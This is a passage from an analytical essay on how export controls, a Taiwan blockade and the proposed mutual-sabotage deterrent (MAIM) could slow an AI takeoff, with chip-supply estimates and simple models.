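A shortage of chips might also push developers to find better algorithms, which would partly defeat the controls. People who make this argument usually point to DeepSeek, which released the language model V3 in December 2024. V3 was about as good as the best downloadable American models. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would cost $5.6 million at the company's assumed price of $2 an hour. Meta had used about 31 million hours on better chips to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released five months earlier.

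Several methods produced the saving. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. It does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are quicker to process than the usual 16-bit ones. DeepSeek's engineers also reserved part of each chip to manage traffic between chips, which helped make up for the H800's slow links. Only the last method was a direct response to export controls. The others would save money for any company, so American companies had the same reason to want them.

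V3 showed that a good team with a few thousand second-rate chips could get close to the frontier in 2024, but not that the controls had failed. DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and the 2023 revision had not yet had much time to make a difference. The $5.6 million leaves out salaries, earlier research and all the experiments that led to the final design, as DeepSeek acknowledges in its report. Comparison with Llama also made the saving look more unusual than it was, because Llama used all its parameters for every piece of text. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was about where one would expect on the existing trend of falling costs. He has an interest in the question as the head of a competitor that supports the controls, but costs had indeed been falling.

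R1, released a month after V3, similarly showed that a Chinese company could quickly reproduce a new American method once it knew the method worked, much as Soviet physicists found the right reactor design once they knew one existed.

Better algorithms don't remove the advantage of having more chips, since a company with more chips can use the same algorithms. DeepSeek published its methods and models, so American companies could use both immediately. If scarcity makes Chinese researchers more inventive and they keep publishing, export controls could speed up the American frontier. In the longer term, the controls may have the opposite effect. Anthropic argues that researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute, so a shortage of chips eventually leads to fewer new ideas. It also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model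 on chips that are banned from sale to China. If those reports are right, DeepSeek did not think efficient algorithms were enough.

### Two chip industries

Decoupling has led China to rebuild technology that already exists elsewhere. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits in an AI chip in 2030, while Nvidia expects to do so in 2028 with much finer circuits. Chinese chips also need their own software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone and poorly documented. The paper expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

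Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's best chip of 2026 and $40,000 for a comparable Nvidia chip. At those prices, Chinese buyers would get 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar from Nvidia, judging by the chips' specifications, but about the same memory speed. Still, Chinese companies have begun to train AI models on domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes the first such training runs, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

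It is hard to say how much of this effort the controls caused, because China launched its main programmes for chip independence years before 2022, as Anthropic points out. The duplicated factories also add chips to the world's supply, though only about 4 per cent of what Nvidia adds. Duplication wastes engineers' time more than chips, and most of those engineers are Chinese.

The Soviet computer industry is a precedent. In the 1960s, Soviet institutes built several families of computers that could not run one another's programs. One of them, the BESM-6, did about a million operations a second and was among the fastest in Europe. Software was scarce, and each family needed its own. IBM had solved this problem in 1964 with the System/360, a range of compatible machines that shared a large library of programs. Western export controls limited what the Soviet Union could buy, and around the end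 of 1969 its leaders decided to work with their Eastern European allies to copy the System/360. Some leading Soviet designers objected. They preferred to work with the British company ICL, because the designers of its machines might have helped them.

The first Soviet copies of IBM computers went into production in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM began delivering the originals. By then IBM was selling the next generation. The copies gave Soviet users compatible machines and a great deal of software, but Soviet engineers had to work out each new design without IBM's help and never caught up. Copying was probably not the only cause, since Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable components. The separation slowed computing in the Soviet bloc, but there is little sign that it slowed IBM, which had not depended on Soviet ideas.

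One would expect roughly the same result if the United States and China separated completely today, except that the American side would lose more, because China contributes far more to AI research than the Soviet Union did to computing.

### Ideas that still cross the border

The separation between American and Chinese AI is far from complete. Chinese companies publish papers and release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. American companies publish less about their best models, but they sell access to them. Rivals can use that access for distillation, which means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. All three compete with the companies they accuse, but Anthropic also quotes a former ByteDance researcher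 who described distillation as a shortcut that saves Chinese companies from building their own data pipelines.

This borrowing probably explains much of why the gap has stayed at months despite the chip shortage. If a follower can copy whatever the leader did six months ago, it stays about six months behind whether it has a seventh of the leader's chips or half. It can't easily overtake the leader this way, because imitating a model's outputs gives a follower few abilities that the model lacks.

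Less AI knowledge may pass between American and Chinese companies in future. Anthropic says that Chinese companies now tend to keep their best models private, and American companies have begun to hold back theirs. Other companies can't distil a model that only its developer can use. During a takeoff driven by the software feedback loop, the most important discoveries would stay inside the company that made them, perhaps for months, so the gap in chips between the two countries would matter much more than it does now. A rival could still get the leader's software all at once by stealing the model itself.

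### Would the leader use its lead to slow down?

Export controls do little to slow the frontier directly, so the case that they slow takeoff depends on what the leader does with its lead. Anthropic's *2028* is the best-known version of this case. It describes a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 because the United States has closed the gaps in its controls and stopped distillation, and another in which it has done neither and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The paper argues that a close race would pressure companies to release models without prudent safety measures, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead, it argues, would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. Anthropic also thinks China would be more willing to talk seriously about safety if it were further behind.

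A leader that uses its lead for delay could lengthen takeoff considerably. If takeoff at full speed lasts 17 months, a six-month delay would extend it to 23 months and an 18-month delay to 35. The leader may be able to pause for longer than its lead suggests, because a follower with a seventh of the chips and nothing to copy would need about 43 months for a doubling of software that took the leader six. So if the leader can keep its models from being stolen, a shortage of compute slows a follower's attempt to catch up during a pause, which a lead in models alone would not do.

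But Anthropic does not say in its paper that American companies would use the lead to slow down. In the paper's favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, and American companies are releasing models that improve in large jumps. The lead would shrink if they were using it to delay. Amodei came closer to the argument in September 2026 when he called for pacing, since the extra year or two he asked for is about as long as the lead Anthropic hopes for in the paper.

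History gives little reason to expect American AI companies to show restraint when they are ahead. They have led Chinese companies since 2023, by more than a year at one point, and none of them stopped developing stronger models. One reason is that they also compete with each other, and a company nine months ahead of DeepSeek may be only weeks ahead of another American company.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is one modest counterexample. The company limited access to the model because it was good at finding software flaws, and gave defenders a chance to fix them first. Mozilla then fixed more security bugs in Firefox in a month than in all of 2025. Holding the model back would have achieved much less if a Chinese company had been about to release an equally capable one. But Anthropic delayed only the release. It kept developing stronger models, and development determines the speed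 of takeoff.

Anthropic also argues for an American lead on the grounds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is stronger evidence about misuse by customers than about whether a Chinese company would slow down if its own AI systems began to behave dangerously.

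### Do the controls make the race worse?

Critics reply that the controls make China more determined to compete. In the formal models, a leader can be more cautious when its lead is longer, but has to be less cautious when enmity is higher, meaning that its rival minds losing more. If controls double both the lead, from 0.2 to 0.4, and enmity, from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's level of caution stays at 0.5. China might also take more risks if it expects to lose, as the trailing players did in the laboratory experiment.

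The evidence for this is mixed. China has retaliated at least once, by withholding materials until H20 sales resumed. It also kept most of the H200s out of the mainland in 2026, although its companies wanted them. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company told an interviewer that getting American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Beijing apparently cares enough about independence to accept slower AI progress for now, which suggests it doesn't expect the race to end within a year or two. The controls have not ended diplomacy either, since Trump and Xi met three times in 2026.

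The United States would also lose the leverage that the controls give it if Chinese chipmakers could supply China's AI developers. While China needs American chips, the United States can offer to sell more in return for limits on how China uses them, or threaten to sell fewer. On Epoch's estimates, China will not be able to supply its own developers before 2030, so for a few years the United States could still use the controls to help slow takeoff, if it decides to.

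## Blockades and the supply of AI chips

The United States can restrict China's access to AI chips, but it gets most of its own from Taiwan, which China claims. American companies design most of the world's AI chips and pay TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) to make them. Unlike export controls, a war or blockade there could slow AI development in the leading country, the United States, as well as in China.

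### The steps that depend on Taiwan

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on the wafer and cuts them apart into dies. In a step called advanced packaging, another plant joins processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base so that data can pass between them quickly.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that Taiwan makes 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. Its share of AI chips is higher. TSMC makes nearly all of the most powerful ones, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025). TSMC also does almost all advanced packaging, according to a *New York Times* article summarised in CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026). The growing importance of packaging has made the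 United States more dependent on Taiwan.

TSMC is building a second base in Arizona and has raised its planned American investment to $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). The first plant there makes about 30,000 wafers a month with a 4-nanometre process (smaller numbers mean newer processes). The analyst Handel Jones estimates that this is 10 to 12 per cent of TSMC's supply (quoted in SETN, 2026, *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況*). The plants in Taiwan make 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month.

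A second Arizona plant, using a 3-nanometre process, should open by the third quarter of 2027. Equipment for a third should start arriving that September, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Arizona will still lag Taiwan, because TSMC expects to be making 1.6-nanometre chips in Taiwan by then, and Taiwanese rules keep overseas plants at least one generation behind.

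In an emergency, TSMC's Arizona plant could supply more AI chips than its share of wafers suggests, because AI chips use only a small part of the company's output. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size, and an Nvidia Blackwell chip uses two. If 70 per cent of the dies work, 30,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 7.5 million chips a year, more than Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The plant would have to turn away its other customers, and it could not make Nvidia's newest chips, which need a 3-nanometre process.

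But those dies would be useless without packaging. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that when TSMC made its first Nvidia GB300 chips in Arizona in July 2026, it still had to fly them to Taiwan for packaging. That was still the case in December. TSMC plans a packaging plant in Arizona and has signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand packaging there, according to *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026). Most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea, so a war that closed Korean ports would leave even a complete Arizona supply chain short of memory.

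### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could interfere with Taiwan's exports without invading. In a customs quarantine, it would declare that ships and aircraft going to or from Taiwan must submit to Chinese inspection, and its coast guard would stop only some of them. In a full blockade, its navy and air force would try to stop nearly all traffic. An invasion would probably include a blockade, along with missile strikes and cyberattacks.

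China could aim a quarantine quite narrowly at AI. AI chips are light and valuable, so they usually travel by air, and Bloomberg Economics thinks China might make aircraft land on the mainland for inspection. Inspectors could let phones and car parts through and hold back AI chips. China would then have something like its own export controls on the United States, while losing and risking much less than it would in a blockade. However, American forces might escort the flights, and TSMC might refuse to send chips by a route on which China could seize them.

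A full blockade would stop chips from leaving and prevent chemicals, fuel and spare parts from arriving. Bloomberg Economics expects companies elsewhere to use up their stocks of chips within weeks. Factories that survived could resume exports after the blockade, but those that had stood idle might need months to restart.

An invasion of Taiwan could destroy its chip factories or disperse the people who run them. Even precise strikes could damage plants near military targets, and engineers may not go to work in a city under attack. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a prediction that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. That prediction now looks too pessimistic, since a factory in Arizona is making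 4-nanometre chips, but the 20-month estimate may be optimistic if TSMC's engineers cannot leave Taiwan.

Bloomberg Economics modelled a war between the United States and China, a year-long blockade, and a period of higher tension without a major crisis. These are its estimates of lost output in the first year:

| | War | Blockade | Higher tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% | – |
| China | 11% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
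| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% | 0.2% |

A war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. The model assumes that output falls in line with the supply of chips, so a blockade would reduce production of advanced electronics by 60 per cent, and a war would reduce it by 75 per cent outside China. The estimates leave out some losses, such as those from a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals, and may understate the effect of a crash in AI shares. But a blockade might not last a year, and Bloomberg Economics itself expects one side to end it much sooner.

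Forecasts of the likelihood of conflict differ. Bloomberg Economics considers higher tension the most likely of its scenarios, and both war and a total blockade unlikely for now. Traders on the prediction market Manifold were more worried. In late 2025 or early 2026, they put the chance of an invasion at about 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. The essay that reports these odds calls the first "maybe a bit high", and its author has bet accordingly. Manifold's users mostly bet play money, which gives them less reason to be careful. The odds probably also exclude blockades and quarantines, which China could start with less preparation and call off if they went badly.

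### How much compute a cut-off would remove

The faster the stock of chips is growing, the more a cut-off costs. If the stock doubles every N months, then M months without new chips leave

2^(−M/N)

of the compute that the world would otherwise have had. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports, which means that it doubled about every nine months. With N = 9, a one-year cut-off leaves 2^(−12/9), or about 40 per cent.

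Factories elsewhere would reduce the loss. If they kept delivering a share s of the chips that the world would have received, the remaining fraction would be

2^(−M/N) + s · (1 − 2^(−M/N)).

| Length of cut-off | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 67% | 77% |
| 12 months | 40% | 46% | 63% |
| 24 months | 16% | 24% | 48% |

The last column uses the same 62 per cent loss for AI chips as for advanced logic chips in general. That is too optimistic today, because so much chip packaging takes place in Taiwan. For a cut-off in late 2026, s is probably between 0 and 0.1, but it could rise well above that once Arizona can package its own chips.

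The effect of a cut-off also depends on how fast computing capacity would otherwise have grown. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found faster growth since 2022. At that rate, a one-year cut-off would leave capacity at only 30 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. If growth slowed to one doubling a year, it would leave capacity at half.

Leading AI companies would not bear the whole loss immediately. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top companies, so these companies could rent or buy chips from other owners. A government could also pool its country's chips. The gain that Berg and Ho expect from pooling would make up for about 20 months of lost growth for the largest American project. A blockade might therefore lead to the kind of merger that Aschenbrenner proposed, and the largest project could keep growing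 for a year or two while everyone else had less compute.

### Research without new chips

A cut-off would slow software progress less if researchers could keep advancing with the chips they already have. Before takeoff, when people still do most of the research, the effect is moderate. Using Greenblatt's exponents, a research team with 40 per cent of the expected compute works at about two thirds of the expected speed. At that speed, a one-year cut-off would delay the arrival date by some months.

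During takeoff, the effect could be much smaller or much larger. The next table uses the earlier example with λ = 1 and r = 2, in which the first doubling of software takes six months on the initial stock of chips. It compares a world in which the stock keeps doubling every nine months with one in which no new chips arrive after takeoff begins.

| Months for a 32-fold gain in software | Chips keep coming | No new chips |
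|---|---|---|
| Research needs only AI labour | 10.8 | 16.9 |
| Research needs labour and experiments | 14.9 | 28.0 |
| Experiments are the only limit | 23.7 | 67.5 |

In the first row, research keeps accelerating on the old chips, and the cut-off adds only six months. The second row uses Greenblatt's exponents. The third assumes that better software neither reduces the compute experiments need nor makes researchers more useful, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last unless more chips arrive. The cut-off then adds more than three and a half years.

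Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Today's AI companies look more like the second than the first, since they report shortages of compute for experiments. The third is probably too pessimistic, because researchers can often learn something from a small experiment. If the first row is right, a blockade would have to begin well before a software-driven takeoff to slow it much.

### Ideas that wait for chips

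A blockade could leave an overhang of ideas instead of chips. Researchers would continue to think of new designs and training methods and try them on small models, but methods that only show their value in very large training runs would have to wait.

Suppose researchers find one such method every two months, and each would make AI systems 10 per cent more efficient. After a two-year blockade, they have 12 untested methods. If all 12 work and their benefits multiply, AI systems become about three times as efficient once there are enough chips to use the methods. Progress that would normally take two years could then happen within a few months.

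The real jump would probably be smaller. Some methods that look good on small models fail on large ones, and researchers often need the result of one large run before they can design the next. A chip shortage also eventually leads to fewer new ideas, as Anthropic argues in China's case. There would be little overhang if all methods worked on existing chips, because developers would have used them already. The jump would be largest if researchers could find ideas with small experiments but needed large training runs to use them.

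New chips would also be more useful after a blockade than before it. In the first row of the table above, software becomes 5.8 times as good in a year without new chips, so a chip that arrives at the end of that year can run 5.8 times as many AI researchers as it could have at the start. The next doubling of software would take two and a half months with the existing stock of chips, but about five weeks if that stock suddenly doubled.

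Whether the stock could grow that suddenly depends on what had happened in Taiwan. At the delivery rate before the blockade, doubling the stock would take 13 months. If TSMC had kept its factories running and stored the chips, nearly a year's output could leave the island at once. Owners might also have finished data centres and power plants during the blockade, so they could install the chips immediately. If an invasion had destroyed the factories, supply would return slowly and most of the jump would have to come from ideas.

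A short blockade could slow AI progress and then be followed by a period of faster progress. It would delay dangerous systems, but people would have less time to examine them during the faster period. The delay would help with safety only if researchers used it for work that did not need new chips, such as studying existing models.

### The Hormuz blockade of 2026

The 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, during the war between the United States and Iran, was a milder test of how war can affect the supply of AI chips. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and before the war about a third of its gas came from Qatar. Qatar also produced about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. Qatar's gas and helium normally leave the Gulf through the strait.

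The blockade did not stop the growth of AI compute. In July, TSMC reported another quarter of record earnings and announced an extra $100 billion for Arizona, according to James. World computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's November figures. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. These totals do not rule out a small effect, because they do not show how much TSMC and its competitors would have produced without the war.

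The war also put data centres in the Gulf at risk from Iranian missiles and drones. Losing all of them would have had a limited effect on world compute, because about 18 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China, and the Gulf states have only part of that.

The Hormuz blockade is weak evidence about the effects of a blockade of Taiwan. Factories can store some gas and helium and buy more from other countries, usually at a higher price, but there is no large supplier of packaged AI chips outside Taiwan. A distant war could still make a Taiwan crisis worse if both happened at the same time, because a gas shortage would leave Taiwan's factories with less power even before a Chinese blockade began.

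### Whether the United States or China would lose more

China would probably suffer more economic damage than the United States. Its expected loss of output is larger in both of Bloomberg Economics' crisis scenarios, and nearly three times as large in a blockade. But the United States would lose more AI chips, because it receives most of those that Taiwan makes, while China already gets some of its own from Huawei.

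By a rough calculation, a two-year halt in Taiwan's chip exports would cut the American advantage over China in AI computing power from about 7:1 to 5:1. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If that grew 2.6-fold, it would reach about 40 million by the end of the year. With 72 per cent of the total, the United States would have about 29 million, and with 10 per cent, China would have 4 million. If exports then stopped and Huawei kept making 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, China would have 5.8 million after two years, while the American total would stay the same. If American plants managed a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, the ratio would be nearly 6:1.

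A Taiwan war would slowly narrow the gap in compute between the United States and China. Even if Huawei doubled its output every year and the United States got no new chips, China would need nearly four years to catch up. In the first two rows of the table of takeoff times, an American takeoff on existing chips would take less time than that.

China's chip supply would suffer too. It would lose legal imports of American chips, and smuggling chips or renting them abroad would become much harder. Huawei could not easily replace its stockpile of foreign memory. For these reasons, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* concludes that the United States might keep much of its advantage, but it describes this conclusion as uncertain and recommends proper modelling.

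The amateur simulation *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) follows two imaginary companies, one American and one Chinese, through an invasion of Taiwan in 2026. The invasion cuts the American company's supply of new chips by a factor of about 12 to 18, but it leads the US government to merge the company with its rivals. If progress is proportional to the square root of compute, the American company keeps its lead unless China steals its model. If progress is proportional to compute itself, the two companies finish at about the same time.

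The second result depends on the assumption that the Chinese company's compute keeps growing fivefold a year despite the war. On Epoch AI's figures, China's own factories could not come close to supporting that growth. The comparison between the two cases is more useful, because it shows how much the value of a lead in chips depends on the need for compute.

A peace settlement could close the gap more than the fighting did. If China controlled Taiwan's exports but had not destroyed the factories, the United States might relax its export controls or give China access to TSMC's technology in return for renewed supplies. An American government that did not expect superintelligence soon might consider this a small concession. Capturing the factories would help China less than such a deal, because China would need TSMC's engineers and the foreign companies that maintain the machines to cooperate.

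### Fear of losing the AI race

Many people have regarded Taiwan's chip industry as a "silicon shield" that protects the island, since China would damage its own economy by attacking. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the AI race could make the industry a target instead. American export controls have already cut China off from TSMC's best chips, so China has less to lose if the factories stop. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage from AI, an attack could serve both to unify Taiwan with China and to slow the American AI programme.

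They also doubt that the United States can meaningfully reduce its dependence on Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. After that, an attack would do less harm to American AI, so a Chinese government that wanted to use this weapon would have a reason to do so soon. New packaging plants in Arizona could reduce the dependence earlier, since packaging is the main thing the United States cannot yet do for itself. In the long run the plants would make Taiwan a less attractive target, but in the meantime they could give China a reason to attack sooner.

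Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect political considerations, rather than AI, to matter most in any Chinese decision to go to war. They list several reasons for China to be cautious, including a weak economy, corruption in the armed forces and a lack of recent combat experience. Chinese leaders may also think talk of superintelligence is exaggerated, which would fit their decision to hold back most of the H200s.

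The limited effect on takeoff gives China another reason to doubt that a blockade would be worthwhile. Stopping TSMC would slow the United States without speeding up China, and the United States would keep the chips it already had. Chinese leaders would be most likely to take the risk if they were convinced that superintelligence was close. But if they waited until takeoff had begun, and research then needed only AI labour, a blockade would lengthen the American takeoff by just six months. An earlier blockade would slow American AI more, but Chinese leaders would have less evidence that they needed it.

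*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a political crisis could start a war over Taiwan before either the US or Chinese government took superintelligence seriously, and that most AI forecasts are wrong to treat such a war as a response to AI. If the two governments came to believe in superintelligence during the war, they might start secret crash programmes and attack each other's chip factories and data centres. The essay predicts that this would leave little room for safety research, although enough sabotage on both sides could delay advanced AI considerably.

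## Two proposals for rivals to hold each other back

Two proposals from 2025 would have both the United States and China slow down, whereas export controls and blockades slow only one side. Under one, each government threatens to disable the other's project if it gets too close to superintelligence. Under the other, both sign a treaty that limits training, chips and research, and let inspectors check compliance.

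### A threat to disable the rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They named the threat mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

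A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has a reason to stop the project. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of the AI, it could dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the AI could threaten every country. The state can therefore threaten to stop the project by means ranging from covert interference to open attacks on data centres. If both sides understand this, neither gains by sprinting, because a sprint would provoke an attack. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count this arrangement, known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as a form of racing.

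The nuclear comparison is loose. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, while MAIM threatens to act before the rival has finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to keep Iran from building a bomb. MAIM doesn't need a guaranteed counterattack, but it does need other things:

- Each state can see roughly how far its rival has got.
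- Both know which step would provoke an attack.
- An attack would do enough damage to be worth fearing.
- After that step, there is still time to notice, decide and act.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of such a step, or red line, is AI research done without people. The software feedback loop would then be at full strength, so this red line is close to the start of takeoff.

### Objections to the red line and the threat

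AI takes over research bit by bit, whereas a missile launch is a single event. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer could take many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew without any single step that would have made an obvious red line. Even METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company's models might have crossed its warning threshold.

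Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested this threat by taking down the power grid. But a country gives up little by leaving another's power grid alone, whereas an AI company approaches the red line just by doing its ordinary work.

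*Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of attack to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, points out this circular reasoning in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a MIRI essay that gives only his own view. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with the ordinary spying that intelligence agencies already do and add inspections later. That is plausible while AI companies are easy to spy on.

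MAIM therefore works best if security stays weak. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* suggests that a government that favours MAIM should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. But if foreign agents can sabotage a data centre, they can probably also steal from it, so a government would find it hard to keep its models open to sabotage and also protect its lead.

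It is also unclear how much an attack would achieve. Developers can restore the last good copy of a model and continue. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the earlier example of a takeoff with r = 2 and λ = 1, a project that lost 11 per cent of its chips at the start would take 19 months instead of 17 to achieve its 32-fold gain in software. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

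Open attacks on buildings could do more damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and produce too much heat to be put underground easily. But attacking them could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike would be worse. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. The United States could also promise massive retaliation, protect its data centres and hide its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation.

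The think tank RAND published another objection in Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose in an attack. So why give in? Let V be what the state would gain from superintelligence, p the chance that an attack stops the project, and C any further harm the attack does. Compared with giving in, carrying on is worth

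(1 − p)V − pC.

If C is zero, the state should carry on unless an attack is certain to work. If p is 0.8, C has to be more than a quarter of V to deter the state, and V might be the value of dominance over every other country. Abecassis likewise concludes that the threat would probably have to extend beyond the AI project itself, which makes escalation more likely.

The RAND argument is weaker if giving in does not mean ending the whole programme. A country that stops just short of fully automated research keeps its data centres, customers and existing models. It could lose all of these in an attack, so they count towards C. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat is useful even against a state that does not give in to it, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

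Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that a race to superintelligence would tempt states to attack each other even if no one had proposed MAIM. They are probably right about the temptation. But if governments came to regard sabotage as legitimate, they might use it more often, including when their intelligence was wrong.

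Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney puts the chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 per cent. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney calls the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. By Delaney's own definition, however, the delay happens before the United States decides whether to back down, so the chance of a delay is 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. All three inputs are guesses, but they also imply a sizeable chance, about 17 per cent, that the United States would refuse to back down after Chinese attacks.

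### Time to act in a fast takeoff

A threat to disable a project is useless if the project finishes first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated research to take months to years to reach superintelligence, which they say would give rivals plenty of time to act. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis finds it plausible that takeoff would be too fast for a rival to identify it and respond.

Even months may not be enough if takeoff accelerates. Suppose a rival needs six months to decide on an attack, prepare it and carry it out. This table compares the leader's software at the moment of the attack with its software at the start of takeoff, using the earlier examples with λ = 1:

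| Software when the rival notices | Software at the attack, r = 2 | Software at the attack, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 2 times as good | 2 times as good |
| 2 times as good | 5.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 4 times as good | 23 times | 6 times |

If r is 0.7, a rival that is slow to notice still faces a fairly similar project when it attacks. If r is 2, a rival that notices after two doublings instead of one attacks a project four times as advanced. By then the leader may have much better defences, or the AI may be out of anyone's control.

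A later attack also causes a shorter delay. With r = 2, destroying half the leader's chips at the start of the takeoff would delay the 32-fold gain by 17 months. The same attack would delay it by less than seven months if it came after the second doubling, and by six weeks if it came after the fourth.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that China could probably keep up with a very slow takeoff, if necessary by stealing American models, so it would have no reason to attack. MAIM therefore works only if takeoff is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to respond. Delaney thinks a takeoff of months to years would probably meet both conditions, although China could still miss a sudden breakthrough.

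### How expecting a fast takeoff could cause a war

How fast governments expect takeoff to be can influence what they do long before it begins. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very rapid takeoff could give a state a decisive advantage. If they are right, a state that expects a very rapid takeoff has a reason to race, and rivals that expect one have a reason to attack before that state finishes.

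Let q be the chance, in a government's opinion, that a rival's project will end in the government's ruin, and D how bad that would be. Let s be the chance that an attack would prevent it, and W the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of a wider war. Attacking looks worthwhile if

q · s · D > W.

If D is five times W and s is one half, a government would attack if it put q above 40 per cent. It might put q at 5 per cent if it expected a gradual takeoff and at 60 per cent if it expected a sudden one. The true speed of takeoff does not appear in the formula, so a mistaken forecast could start a war as easily as a correct one.

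Katzke and Futerman think a rival might choose a limited attack, hoping the war would stay limited too. They think a country can race without a serious risk of such an attack only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, don't find out about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. None of these conditions is reassuring. A project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide, and if rivals have a good chance of winning, the leader is far from certain to win.

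Countries that cannot compete in AI may be the most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. But Delaney doubts that even superintelligence could easily disable every nuclear weapon, since a country can keep its launch systems off any network, and argues that a few dozen surviving warheads would be enough for retaliation. A government that believed this would have less to fear from a rival's AI and less reason to attack.

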